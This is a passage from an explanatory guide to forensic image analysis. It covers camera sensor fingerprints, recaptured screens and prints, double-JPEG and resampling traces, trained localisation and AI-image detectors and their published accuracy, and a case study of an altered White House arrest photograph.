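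Many models had low false positive rates, but the rate was 8.5% for the iPhone 11 Pro, 18.1% for the Samsung Galaxy S10 at its 12-megapixel setting, and 99.2% for the Fujifilm X-T30. The Fujifilm files record each camera's serial number, which confirmed that the pictures came from different cameras. Twelve of the 13 iPhone models stayed below 1%, though even the iPhone X's 0.8% is 800 times the 2009 rate. Raising the threshold did not help, because pictures from the wrong device often scored well above the median for pictures from the right one.

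On the iPhones, most of the false matches came from portrait mode. The researchers could not explain the others. The Huawei Mate 20 Pro had a false positive rate of 27.4% at 20 megapixels and no false positives at 40, which suggested that combining neighbouring pixels caused the false matches. But another Huawei phone that also combines pixels had almost none.

Researchers have since found remedies for particular phones. In *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern*, Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez (2025) found that after portrait mode blurs the background, the iPhone adds artificial grain so that the blurred part does not look unnaturally smooth. The grain comes from a base pattern fixed for a given model and iOS version, so portraits from two different iPhones resemble each other. When the researchers left the grainy areas out of the comparison, most of the false matches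 that Iuliani's team had found among three iPhone 11 Pro users disappeared. Raising the threshold to 160 left only one error, a missed match.

The global versions of Samsung's Galaxy S9 and S10 share a diagonal pattern that is stronger than the fingerprint. The remedy for these phones was to take the reference pictures in raw format, which bypasses the phone's processing. False matches fell to zero at the threshold of 60, and the test still matched 94% of one S10's own pictures to it. An examiner can only do this with the phone in hand, and Samsung's mid-range A5 series cannot save raw files. The Galaxy A56, released in 2025, still has a shared pattern.

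The most recent test, by Loison, Bammey and colleagues in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (2026), covers phones that are now common. They collected 40 pictures from each of 30 phones, half for reference and half for testing, and compared each test picture only with phones of the same model and software version. To hold false matches to 5%, they had to set the threshold for the usual score between 213 and 2,652, depending on the phone and its software. Many true matches fell below those thresholds.

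They then corrected each picture's score against the candidate phone by subtracting its average score against the other phones of that model and software version. They reasoned that whatever all those phones share cannot identify one of them.

| Phone | True matches found, usual score | True matches found, corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 Pro XL | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro | 50.8% | 60.0% |
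| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, three software versions | 30.0–51.7% | 44.0–70.0% |
| Apple iPhone 17 Pro Max, three software versions | 11.2–32.5% | 77.5–93.8% |

The improvement suggests that the phones' own fingerprints are still present beneath the shared pattern. Loison and colleagues do not consider the method ready for casework. They had at most six phones in any group, and a 5% false positive rate is far too high for a court. The corrected score also assumes that the right phone is among the candidates, which is in dispute when police have seized one suspect's phone.

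These errors matter less when the question is whether a camera was involved at all. A shared pattern can make two Galaxy phones look like one, which could falsely implicate a suspect who owns the other, but it still suggests that a Galaxy phone processed the picture. How far an examiner can rely on this depends on where the pattern comes from. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues report in their Samsung paper that Jan Butora and Patrick Bas traced many false matches between larger cameras to a pattern that Adobe's software adds when it develops raw files. Such a pattern is poor evidence of a camera, because the software could presumably also add it to pictures that no camera took.

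### When nobody has the camera

An examiner doesn't always need the device to run a fingerprint test. Iuliani and colleagues built every fingerprint from pictures that Flickr users had posted, and an examiner can build one from pictures that all sides agree came from the camera. An examiner can also test whether two pictures share a source.

Without reference pictures, the examiner has to rely on traces that many cameras share. Demosaicing leaves one, because a program can predict colour values more accurately where the camera calculated them than where it measured them. The prediction error therefore varies in a repeating pattern that matches the colour filter. In a camera image this pattern should cover the whole frame, unless resizing or strong compression has removed it.

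Lens traces are harder to use. Lenses misalign colours slightly, which gives sharp edges thin coloured fringes. These fringes usually widen towards the borders of the frame and line up with its centre, so an object pasted in from another position may have fringes that point the wrong way. SWGDE lists these fringes and lens distortion among the features to examine. But cameras correct much of this in software, and a model trained on photographs can learn to produce fringes.

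Apple's artificial grain is a stronger trace. In a test on 10,079 pictures, a program that searched for this grain pattern detected it in 401 of 402 iPhone portraits, with no false positives among the rest. It also identified the version of the pattern correctly each time, which narrows down the phone model and software. The pattern covers only the blurred parts of a portrait, so the sharp face in the foreground needs its own test.

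Some classifiers look for sensor noise in general. *Advanced Synthetic Image Detection Using Hybrid Feature Extraction* (2026) reports 95% accuracy for a method that uses fingerprint features to tell real photographs from pictures made with OpenAI's DALL·E. Its precision was 0.93, so about 7% of the pictures it flagged were misclassified. This kind of test doesn't compare the image with a known camera, so it cannot give the positive evidence that a match gives, and a genuine photograph that has lost its noise may well fail it.

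### SWGDE's two phones

In SWGDE's example of the two seized phones, before attempting a match, the analyst checks that the pictures' average brightness is above the level the test needs, because the fingerprint gets stronger as the light increases.

The analyst then calculates the noise pattern of each relevant picture, takes new reference images with both phones, and calculates a pattern for each phone. The analyst compares the pattern of every questioned picture with that of each phone, which gives a correlation value for each pair, and uses these values to form the opinion that one of the phones took the pictures. A second trained person reviews the result independently, and the report sets out the request, material, methods, results and basis for the opinion.

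This procedure needs an extra control for phones made in the last few years. If one of the seized phones were a Galaxy S25 Ultra, a score of several hundred could come from another S25 Ultra with the same software. Testing several other phones of the same model, which the example does not do, would show how high the wrong phone can score. The second seized phone can help with this only if it is the same model. Raw reference pictures would also help, if the phone can take them.

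Even a sound match leaves open the possibility that the phone photographed a picture on a screen.

### Photographs of screens and prints

A sensor measures light, whether the light comes from a street or from a monitor showing a picture of a street. Someone who generates a picture, displays it and photographs the display gets a file with a genuine fingerprint over the whole frame, a real demosaicing pattern and accurate metadata. Photographing or scanning a displayed or printed picture is called *recapture*. The file is a real recording of a screen, but the event shown on the screen may never have happened. Recapture is the main gap in the fingerprint test because it produces the test's most convincing result.

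Recapturing an image from a screen leaves its own traces. The screen's pixel grid can interfere with the sensor's grid and produce moiré, the rippling bands familiar from photographs of televisions, though a careful photographer can avoid much of it. Mehta, Sagar and Kumari (2024), in *Domain Generalized Recaptured Screen Image Identification Using SWIN Transformer*, review other signs. The second lens adds blur, contrast rises because the screen and the camera each adjust the tones, and the colours may take on a tint. *Learning Feature Disentanglement and Dynamic Fusion for Recaptured Image Forensic* (2022) mentions plainly visible signs, including the edge of the device, reflections on the glass, a finger and a mouse pointer.

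Trained classifiers detect recapture well on images similar to their training data. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026), which describes a program meant to stop people from forwarding photographs of private screens, reports 98.89% accuracy on its own test set but notes weakness on high-quality shots of modern OLED displays. Earlier methods also exceeded 98% accuracy on single collections of images. Mehta and colleagues reached about 82% to 86% accuracy when they tested across collections made with different devices and in different conditions.

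Vinogradov (2026), in *Receipt Replay OOD*, measured how much detection worsened on new material. He trained three models to recognise identity documents photographed from a screen, then tested them on 497 ordinary photographs of shop receipts and 804 photographs of receipts on screens. He scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random screen photograph as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 50% is guessing. The models scored between 87% and 90% on identity documents, but 48%, 65% and 82% on receipts. The model that scored 82% used a network already trained on a large general collection of images. A disputed photograph is almost by definition new material, so the receipt scores are the better guide to casework.

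Recapture also weakens most detectors that look for generator traces. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) printed, projected or displayed 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures, then photographed or scanned the results. Of 17 detectors, 16 became worse at recognising the generated pictures. One that had caught 90.62% of them caught only 0.05% after recapture, because it labelled almost every picture real, including 99.98% of the real photographs. The detector with the best overall record fell from 93.52% to 64.34%. When a picture shows signs of recapture, a verdict of "real" from such a detector is very weak evidence.

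The first camera's fingerprint can sometimes survive printing. Goljan, Fridrich and Lukáš (2008) identified cameras from scanned prints, with success depending mainly on accurate alignment in the scanner, the quality of the printing and paper, and the size of the picture. Finding another camera's fingerprint beneath that of the scanner or phone would show that the printed picture began at least partly as a photograph. Not finding one would show almost nothing, since few fingerprints survive both printing and recapture.

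Neighbouring shots may show the room with the monitor in it. Some phones also save a depth map with their portrait pictures, which records how far away each part of the scene was. If the phone measured depth with two cameras or a laser sensor, a photographed screen should appear flat in the map, even if the street on it looks deep. Some iPhones instead use machine learning to estimate depth from a single camera. Those maps are less useful because the estimate may reflect the apparent depth of the picture on the screen.

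## Finding and locating edits

A gap in the sensor fingerprint can expose an edit, but finding one requires reference pictures from the camera. Other tests need only the disputed file. In these, the examiner picks a trace that should be uniform across an untouched picture, works out what it should look like, and searches for a region where it looks different.

Such a region shows that two parts of the picture have different histories, but not which part was added. The larger part may be the added one, for example if someone cut a person out of one photograph and put them in front of a street from another.

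### Gaps left by two compressions

JPEG compression leaves one of the most useful of these traces. The camera rounds the 64 numbers for each block once, using its compression table. Anyone who edits the picture then has to save it again. *Block-level Double JPEG Compression Detection for Image Forgery Localization* (2020) explains that the untouched blocks end up with traces of two compressions and the changed blocks with traces of one.

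Suppose that, for one of the 64 numbers, the camera's step is 7 and the editing program's step is 3. When the editing program opens the file, every value in the untouched part is a multiple of 7. The program divides these multiples by 3 and rounds them:

| Value after the camera's save | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 3 | 0 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 7 | 9.33 | 11.67 |
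| Stored number (bin) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

In the background, a chart of how often each stored number occurs has bars at 0, 2, 5, 7, 9, 12 and so on, with nothing at 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 11. The pattern repeats every seven bins. A pasted figure never went through the camera's rounding, so its values fall in every bin. A value of 9 in the figure is stored as 3, but in the background the camera would have rounded it to 7 and the editing program would have stored 2.

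A block with a value in bin 3 therefore probably belongs to the pasted part, while a value in bin 2 could come from either. *Large-Scale and Fine-Grained Evaluation of Popular JPEG Forgery Localization Schemes* (2018) describes a detector, by Lin and colleagues, that turns this into a probability for each block. If $x$ is the bin, then

$$P(\text{pasted} \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{pasted})}{P(x \mid \text{pasted}) + P(x \mid \text{untouched})}$$

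In the example, original values from 4 to 10 all fall in bin 2 if the block is untouched, but only 5, 6 and 7 do if it is pasted. If those values are about equally common, a number in bin 2 gives a probability of 3/(3 + 7), or 30%, that the block is pasted. A number in bin 3 gives 100%. The detector combines the results for many of the 64 numbers into a map with one probability per block.

Real charts are messier because the examiner doesn't know in advance which blocks are pasted, so the chart for the whole picture mixes pasted blocks with the rest. Kwon, Nam and colleagues (2021), in *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization*, add that programs round differently and that converting the numbers back to pixels loses a little more information. As a result, some values fall into bins that should be empty.

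The gaps also depend on the order of the steps. If the camera's step is 3 and the editing program's is 7, no bin is empty. According to a formula from Kwon and colleagues, 9 original values feed every third bin and 6 feed each of the others, which is a much fainter pattern. If the second step is equal to the first or a multiple of it, the repeating pattern disappears. Heavy compression in a messaging service's final save can therefore hide an edit that a high-quality save would have exposed.

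### Shifted grids, resized parts and cloned areas

The gaps appear only where both saves divided the picture into the same blocks. A figure cut from another JPEG has its own block grid, which can sit in 64 positions relative to the background's, and only one of them lines up. *Deep Multi-scale Discriminative Networks for Double JPEG Compression Forensics* (2019) uses this 1-in-64 chance to justify treating a pasted JPEG region as if it had been compressed only once.

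The old JPEG grid of a pasted figure may still be visible as faint edges every eight pixels that don't line up with the new grid. According to *Aligned and Non-Aligned Double JPEG Detection Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), methods built for aligned grids fail on shifted ones, so finding the old grid takes different methods. A shift limited to one region points to a paste. If the old grid is shifted by the same amount across the whole frame, somebody probably just cropped the picture.

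**Resampling.** A forger usually has to resize or rotate a pasted figure to make it fit, and the editing program then calculates new pixels from the old ones. The simplest method turns a row of pixels with values 10, 20 and 40 into 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 when doubling its width. Every second pixel is exactly the average of its neighbours, which would rarely happen throughout a region of an untouched photograph. Other enlargements and rotations leave more complicated relationships between pixels that still repeat at regular intervals, and a program can search for them block by block.

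Enlarging is easier to detect than shrinking, because shrinking discards pixels. Later JPEG compression weakens the traces of both. Resizing the whole picture leaves a trace everywhere, so the trace is evidence of a paste only where it differs between regions. Even then, the difference may come from a phone merging exposures.

**Cloned areas.** A forger may hide something by copying another part of the same picture over it. Both parts come from the same exposure, so tests that look for foreign noise are likely to find nothing. The examiner can instead search for repeated areas. Kwon and colleagues describe a 2011 method by Amerini and others that picks out distinctive points, such as corners, and describes the surroundings of each one in numbers that change little when the area is resized or rotated. The method then pairs points whose descriptions match. A group of pairs separated by the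 same distance and direction suggests a clone.

Real scenes contain repeats, such as rows of windows. The random noise in two genuine windows should differ, whereas a cloned window has the same noise as its source. Heavy compression can remove the noise from both. A match does not show which area is the original, but if one has resampling traces, it is probably the copy.

### Noise, light and focus

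A figure cut from a picture taken in poor light is usually grainier than the sunlit background it is pasted into. One method that Kwon and colleagues review divides the picture into tiles and estimates the noise in each, so that a grainy figure stands out. But noise also varies with brightness and texture, and phones smooth some areas more than others. The blurred background of an unedited Samsung portrait would probably look as if it came from another picture. The examiner should compare areas of similar brightness and texture, and check how the phone model treats them.

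After compression, light and focus are easier to check than cues that depend on fine pixel detail. If a scene has one light source, lines drawn from points on shadows through the points that cast them should all meet at one place when extended. A pasted figure's line may miss it. Objects at the same distance from the lens should also be about equally sharp. Yu, Ma and Guo (2026), in *When 2D Cues Fail*, note that physical checks like these are easy to interpret but rest on strong assumptions. A lamp outside the frame is enough to break the shadow test. Inconsistent light is also not specific to editing, since wholly synthetic pictures can have it too.

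Findings from different tests can support each other, as in SWGDE's example of the suspected exploitation pictures, where only one part of one picture had 8×8 blocking. This is the reverse of the example with steps of 7 and 3, because here the odd region has a compression history that the rest lacks. Most likely, someone pasted that part from a JPEG into a picture that had never been a JPEG, then saved the result without lossy compression. Compressing the finished picture would have put blocks across the whole frame.

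The blocking alone would be weaker evidence, since blocks are easier to see in smooth areas than in busy ones. But the light, scale and depth of field were also wrong in the same part of the picture. Compression comes from the file's history, while the other features come from the scene and the lens, so a single accident is unlikely to explain all of them. The analyst based the opinion that someone manipulated the picture on this agreement. If the analyst had found nothing, SWGDE would have allowed the opinion that manipulation was unlikely, but the guide also states that it is impossible to prove a negative.

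### Trained localisation models

*Localisation* means marking which part of a file was changed. In most recent research on it, models are trained on thousands of edited pictures, each with a mask that marks the changed pixels. The trained model gives each pixel in a new picture a score between 0 and 1, and researchers usually count pixels scoring above 0.5 as edited. Some models specialise in particular traces. CAT-Net, by Kwon and colleagues, analyses the ordinary pixels together with the numbers stored in the JPEG file, and TruFor combines the pixels with a map of the noise.

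The usual measure of accuracy is the F1 score. Suppose someone changed 100,000 pixels, and a model marks 80,000, of which 60,000 are correct. Its precision is 75% (60,000 of 80,000) and its recall is 60% (60,000 of 100,000). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

*A Unified Framework for Image Manipulation Localization Under Multi-Type Weak Supervision* (2026) favors F1 over AUC, another common measure, because most pixels in an edited picture are untouched, which inflates AUC scores.

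In *GIFTBench*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on older collections of edited pictures and a new collection of 115,013. The table shows F1 scores for three models trained under the same established procedure.

| Test pictures | TruFor | IML-ViT | SparseViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia (spliced) | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| CASIA v1 (spliced and cloned) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Coverage (cloned) | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
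| NIST16 (mixed) | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GIFTBench, spliced | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| GIFTBench, cloned | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| GIFTBench, objects removed | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The highest scores come from old, small collections. Columbia dates from 2004 and has only 180 edited pictures, according to *EfficientIML* (2025). *Impostor* (2026) observes that the splices and clones in such early collections tend to have fairly fixed patterns. The same models do much worse on the GIFTBench pictures, especially where someone removed an object and filled the space. Those removals include both traditional and learned filling methods.

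Models score much higher on material that resembles their training data. Yu and colleagues trained several models briefly, and one of them, Mesorch, scored 0.67 on CASIA v1, whose sister collection was in the training data, but only 0.20 on In-the-Wild, a set of 201 splices. SparseViT, which Dou and colleagues trained only on spliced pictures, scored 0.92 on new splices, 0.67 on clones and 0.44 on removals.

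Dou and colleagues also found that the models mostly missed unfamiliar edits and rarely marked the wrong area instead. An empty map is therefore weak evidence that a picture is unedited. The scores are less helpful for judging a map that marks something, because Dou and colleagues calculated them only on edited pictures. A high F1 shows how well a model outlines an existing edit, but not how often it marks part of an untouched photograph. A laboratory needs to measure that itself, on genuine pictures similar to the disputed one.

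Sharing a picture online lowers the scores further for most models. *From Passive Perception to Active Memory* (2025) tested edited pictures before and after the compression that social platforms apply. SparseViT's score fell from 0.56 to 0.37 after WeChat and to 0.51 after WhatsApp. Mesorch's fell from 0.70 to 0.58 after WeChat and to 0.68 after WhatsApp.

The models may be responding to how odd an edit looks as well as to forensic traces. In *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?*, Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used AI editing tools to replace the same object in a photograph twice, once with something that fitted the scene and once with something absurd. The nine models they tested were less accurate on the plausible edit in 26 of 27 comparisons. Forgers will normally choose plausible edits, so scores on odd-looking ones probably overstate accuracy in casework.

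A localisation map is best used as a lead. If it marks a figure, the examiner can check that figure for missing compression gaps, a shifted grid or a different noise level, and report those findings. But agreement between the map and one of these tests can be weaker evidence than it looks. CAT-Net already relies on compression traces, so finding the same traces by hand partly repeats its test.

### The White House arrest photograph

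With all of these tests, the examiner infers that an earlier version existed. An examiner who has that version can instead subtract one picture from the other to see the change directly.

On 22 January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest inside a church in St Paul, Minnesota. According to the Associated Press, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest showing Levy Armstrong with a neutral expression on X at 10:21 a.m. Eastern time. At 10:54 the White House posted a version in which she is in tears. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* called that version highly realistic and noted that the change was apparent only beside the earlier picture.

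Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, overlaid the two images. The arresting officer's body, the background and a pixelated blur hiding the officer's face were the same in both. The blur is the most useful detail because somebody added it after the picture was taken, so two separate shots of the same moment would be unlikely to share it exactly. The Associated Press also found the officer's badge and the lights behind the curtain in the same positions in both. Hany Farid made his own overlay and concluded that the White House version had been manipulated, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*.

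An overlay alone cannot show which version was altered. Image searches reported in The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) found the earliest copy of the calm version in Noem's posts and the earliest copy of the crying version on the White House account. The order of posting is good evidence but not conclusive, since someone can publish an original after an altered copy. There was also evidence from outside the files. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the arrest, said her client had been calm, and Fortune (2026) reported that Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day. A White House spokesman answered questions about the change with "The memes will continue," and the White House did not deny it.

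The search for signs of AI gave much less certain results. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes asking Google's chatbot, Gemini, to check the picture for the SynthID watermark. Gemini first answered that Google's AI had probably generated or modified at least part of the picture. In a second test, it called the crying version an authentic photograph and did not mention SynthID. In a third, it said the picture was not made with Google's AI. In CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*, Farid said the editor had probably used AI but that the method was not clear.

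This uncertainty affects what to call the file, but not the finding that someone changed the face in an existing photograph. An overlay of screenshots is too coarse to rule out that an AI tool recomputed every pixel, which would make the file a re-rendered recording.

Comparing a picture with an earlier version cannot show that the picture is wholly synthetic, because a wholly synthetic picture has no earlier version. A successful comparison also does not show that the earlier version came from a camera. The overlay would have looked the same if Noem's picture had itself been generated. The evidence that the arrest took place as Noem's version shows it comes from the witnesses and the video.

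### Error level analysis and resaved files

*Error level analysis* is a popular test available on free websites. It resaves a JPEG at a known quality, subtracts the result from the disputed picture, and displays the difference as a mostly dark image with bright patches. In theory, areas that have already been saved several times change little when saved again, so a recently added object should look brighter than its surroundings.

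The brightness of a patch depends heavily on what the picture shows, so a bright patch does not prove editing, though people often treat it as proof. In a clear sky, most of the 64 numbers in each block are already zero and stay zero whatever the rounding step is, so the sky looks dark whether or not someone pasted it in. Hair, printed text and sharp edges have many nonzero numbers, which rounding changes, so they look bright even in an untouched photograph. The test has no agreed threshold for suspicious brightness. At most it can suggest where to look, and comparing areas of similar texture makes it a little more useful.

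Another mistake is to treat ordinary resaving as tampering. Gaps in the compression chart across the whole frame show that the picture was saved twice, which can happen when someone crops a holiday photograph or sends it through a messaging app. SWGDE's *Guidelines for Forensic Image Analysis* direct the examiner to changes that affect a picture's meaning or content, such as adding bruises to a face. Double compression suggests an edit of that kind only when one region lacks it or has a different compression history.

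Double compression has the same effect on any picture, so it is a mistake to take it as a sign that a picture began in a camera, as some people do. If a generation service saves its output with a step of 7 and the user saves it again with a step of 3, the stored numbers fall in bins 0, 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12, as a photograph's would.

Sharing a picture can add the second save even if the user edits nothing. *TrueFake* (2025) reports posting 60,000 real and synthetic pictures to each of three social networks, which resized and recompressed them. X left pictures of up to 768×768 pixels unchanged, so a small picture can pass through it without another compression. If someone pastes a figure into a generated picture that is already a JPEG, the background can have the gaps while the figure lacks them. The examiner can then correctly report an edit in a picture that no camera took.

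## Finding signs that software made the whole image

Tests for edits look for a part of a picture that differs from the rest. When a model makes a whole picture at once, every part comes from the same process, so the picture can pass these tests just as an untouched photograph does.

For example, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-generated face through FotoForensics, a free website that relies mainly on error level analysis, in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* The resulting map was almost featureless.

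They also had investigators with police experience use three edit-detection tools on 100 images. With each tool, the investigators called 81% of the AI-generated pictures fake, but with one of them, InVID & WeVerify, they also called 62% of the real photographs fake. Some of those photographs had ordinary edits, which may explain part of the 62%. Even so, the two rates are close enough that a verdict of "fake" reached with that tool is very weak evidence of synthesis.

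Better evidence comes from regularities that a generator leaves in the pixels, or from a scene that no camera could have recorded.

### Patterns from enlarging a small grid

Many image models first generate an image on a small internal grid and then enlarge it. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, each grid cell represents a block of eight by eight pixels, and the program doubles the grid's width and height three times to reach full size.

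A model can enlarge a row of equal values, 100, 100, 100, by putting a zero after each one and then applying a filter that adds half of each neighbour to the value at each position. The zeros become 100 and the original values stay at 100, so the row is smooth. But a model learns its filters from examples, and the filters are rarely perfect. If this one multiplies the centre value by 1.02 instead of 1, the row becomes 102, 100, 102, 100. The ripple is too faint to see, but it repeats every two pixels across the whole picture. Each later doubling stretches the existing ripples, so patterns that repeat every four or eight pixels can also appear.

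A Fourier spectrum makes such ripples visible by showing how strongly each possible repeating pattern is present in the picture. In the example, the row alternates between 1 above and 1 below its average of 101. To measure this two-pixel pattern, the program multiplies the pixels alternately by +1 and −1 and averages the results. The ripple contributes 1 to this average however long the row is, while the contribution from random noise shrinks as the row gets longer. Over 1,000 pixels, noise of 5 grey levels shrinks to about 0.16, so the ripple is about six times as strong.

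Examiners usually remove the scene first, using the same denoising step as for sensor fingerprints, and then compute the spectrum of the residual. Regular ripples in the residual appear in the spectrum as isolated bright dots. PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* describes a talk in which Hany Farid showed an AI-generated picture of four captured soldiers. Its residual had a star-like pattern that did not match a camera's.

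Averaging helps when the pattern is too faint or irregular to stand out in one picture. The examiner collects pictures from the suspected generator, all of the same size, and averages their residuals. Whatever the generator adds every time stays, and the rest mostly cancels. With 100 pictures, noise of 5 grey levels falls to 0.5. The examiner can then correlate the average with the residual of the disputed picture, as in a camera comparison. A sensor fingerprint belongs to one device, but everybody who uses the same version of a model gets the same pattern, so a match is evidence about the software but not about who used it.

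A bright dot in the spectrum does not by itself show that a generator was used, because cameras and ordinary processing also leave repeating patterns. Demosaicing leaves one that repeats every two pixels, JPEG blocks repeat every eight, and resizing adds others. The examiner therefore needs reference spectra from cameras and from generators, put through the same resizing and compression as the disputed file. Cropping barely changes the spectrum, but enlarging a picture by 50% turns an eight-pixel pattern into a twelve-pixel one.

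Compression can remove the evidence altogether. *FAIR* (2026) notes that JPEG destroys fine texture, and the ripple, which repeats every two pixels, is the finest detail an image can hold.

Another test uses the enlarging step. Stable Diffusion has one component that shrinks a picture to the small grid and another that expands it again. A picture made by the second component should change very little when it is shrunk and expanded again, while a photograph should lose more detail. The test needs no training, but its results depend on choices that seem minor, such as how the lost detail is measured. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) tried it on 800 photographs and 700 pictures from seven older generators. On the measure used for Vinogradov's receipt test, where 0.5 is guessing, one way of measuring the lost detail scored 0.740 and another scored 0.825. After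 strong JPEG compression, the first rose to 0.762 and the second fell to 0.776. None of these scores would justify a firm opinion on a single picture.

### What a detector's score means

A developer can train a detector without specifying in advance which trace it should look for. The developer collects photographs and generated pictures, and the detector gives each one a score, usually between 0 for real and 1 for generated. An automatic procedure compares the scores with the right answers and adjusts the detector's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developer tests the detector on pictures it was not trained on, and usually counts any score above 0.5 as "generated".

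A detector can learn any difference between the photographs and the generated pictures it is trained on, whether or not the difference has to do with generation. In GenImage, a standard collection, the photographs are JPEGs and the generated pictures are not, so a detector can score well by recognising compression. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reduces the problem by compressing all the generated pictures too. A detector trained without that precaution might flag a photograph saved in another format and pass a generated picture saved as a JPEG.

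A detector score of 0.95 does not mean that the disputed picture has a 95% chance of being synthetic. The score depends on the training material, which is often half real and half generated, and on which generators the developer included. On other material, a detector can give an extreme score and still be wrong. *FAIR* reports errors by a standard detector at confidence above 0.9, and Rettinger and colleagues found that confidence often stayed high when public tools missed a fake.

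Detection tools also differ in what their scores mean. DecopyAI and FaceOnLive, two free online detectors, give the estimated chance that a picture is fake. A third, Bitmind, gives a confidence score for its answer, whether that answer is real or fake, so a score of 95% can mean that the tool classified the picture as real. An examiner who copies only the number into a report could reverse its meaning.

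### New generators and compressed files

The most useful test results for an examiner come from generators that were not in a detector's training data, because the source of a disputed picture is usually unknown. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 16 published detectors and one of their own in *DailyBench*. They took photographs from a large web collection, had a program describe each one in words, and gave the descriptions to seven recent generators, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 2, both from 2026. The researchers also discarded unattractive or very small pictures.

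The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on real pictures and its accuracy on generated ones, so guessing would score 50%. Several detectors that had scored 91% to 96% on GenImage, whose newest generator dates from 2022, scored between 52% and 79% on the new pictures. The detectors failed in very different ways, which the averages don't show. The table shows five of the detectors as their developers released them.

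| Detector | Genuine photographs flagged | Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures caught | FLUX.2 pictures caught | Nano Banana 2 pictures caught | GPT-Image 2 pictures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniFD | about 1% | 3% | under 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DINO-Det | about 6% | 74% | 51% | 29% | 54% |
| PROBE | about 12% | 97% | 29% | 42% | 36% |
| NPR | about 38% | 63% | 66% | 59% | 91% |
| LOTA | about 92% | 92% | 89% | 90% | 96% |

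UniFD classified nearly everything as real and LOTA classified nearly everything as fake, so neither did better than random guessing. NPR detected 91% of the GPT-Image 2 pictures, but it also flagged more than a third of the genuine photographs. ForgeLens, which the table omits, detected 99% of the GPT-Image 2 pictures and none of the Nano Banana 2 pictures. The samples from these two commercial generators were fairly small, but the difference between ForgeLens's two detection rates is far too large to be due to chance.

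*Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports a similar drop in performance when all the detectors are trained only on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One detector, NPR, scored 88% on GenImage but averaged 70% across seven collections, some of them gathered from social media.

Newer training material helps a great deal. Jiang and colleagues retrained the detectors on 24,000 photographs and pictures generated by Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba. They then tested them on pictures from seven generators, one of which was a later version of Qwen-Image and six of which were absent from the training material. The next table gives accuracy across all seven, including results for their own detector, FPD, and for compressed test pictures. JPEG quality runs up to 100, and lower settings discard more detail.

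| Detector | Before retraining | Retrained | Retrained, JPEG quality 75 | Retrained, JPEG quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniFD | 49.8% | 79.0% | 78.8% | 70.9% |
| NPR | 67.5% | 89.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |
| LTD | 56.0% | 92.8% | 93.4% | 78.3% |
| DINO-Det | 76.5% | 92.6% | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| FPD | 79.8% | 96.0% | 95.2% | 88.7% |

Most of these detectors lost little at quality 75 and clearly more at quality 50. NPR, which examines relationships between neighbouring pixels, lost 11 points at quality 75. *RA-Det* (2026) also found, under much milder compression, that detectors of local pixel traces lost more accuracy than UniFD, which uses the features of a general-purpose image model. However, a detector that starts near 50% is of little use even if compression barely affects it.

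A single round of compression is also a mild test, since a disputed file may have been through several platforms. Detection was far less reliable on the pictures that Li and colleagues recaptured in 2025 by photographing screens and prints.

### How quickly the results age

UniFD was built to replace an outdated detector. In *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Image Synthesis Tasks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) recount that an earlier classifier had learned the fine noise of one family of generators, called GANs. It labelled as real every picture made by the newer diffusion models, which work by removing noise step by step. UniFD's designers replaced the classifier's learned features with those of a general-purpose image model, and the new detector coped much better with unfamiliar generators. Three years later, in the test by Jiang and colleagues, it detected none of the Nano Banana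 2 or GPT-Image 2 pictures.

A new detector can do badly even on generators older than itself. PROBE, OmniAID and LTD all appeared in 2026, but they averaged only 70.6%, 63.8% and 56.0% in the same test, where five of the seven generators dated from 2024 or 2025.

Retraining a detector on new pictures does not ensure that it works on older ones either. After training on pictures from Qwen-Image, LTD scored 92.8% on pictures from the seven recent generators but averaged 59.7% on collections of older pictures from the internet, including some made with DALL·E 3 and Midjourney. The collections also differ in subject and processing, so the generators may not be the only cause of the gap. An examiner with a picture from 2023 could get a less accurate result from the newest version of a tool than from an older one.

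Rettinger and colleagues recommend treating a tool's output as a time-stamped assessment, because developers may update its model. For a laboratory, that means recording the tool's version and the date, and testing that version on pictures from the generators that were available when the disputed file first appeared.

### Vanishing points, shadows and reflections

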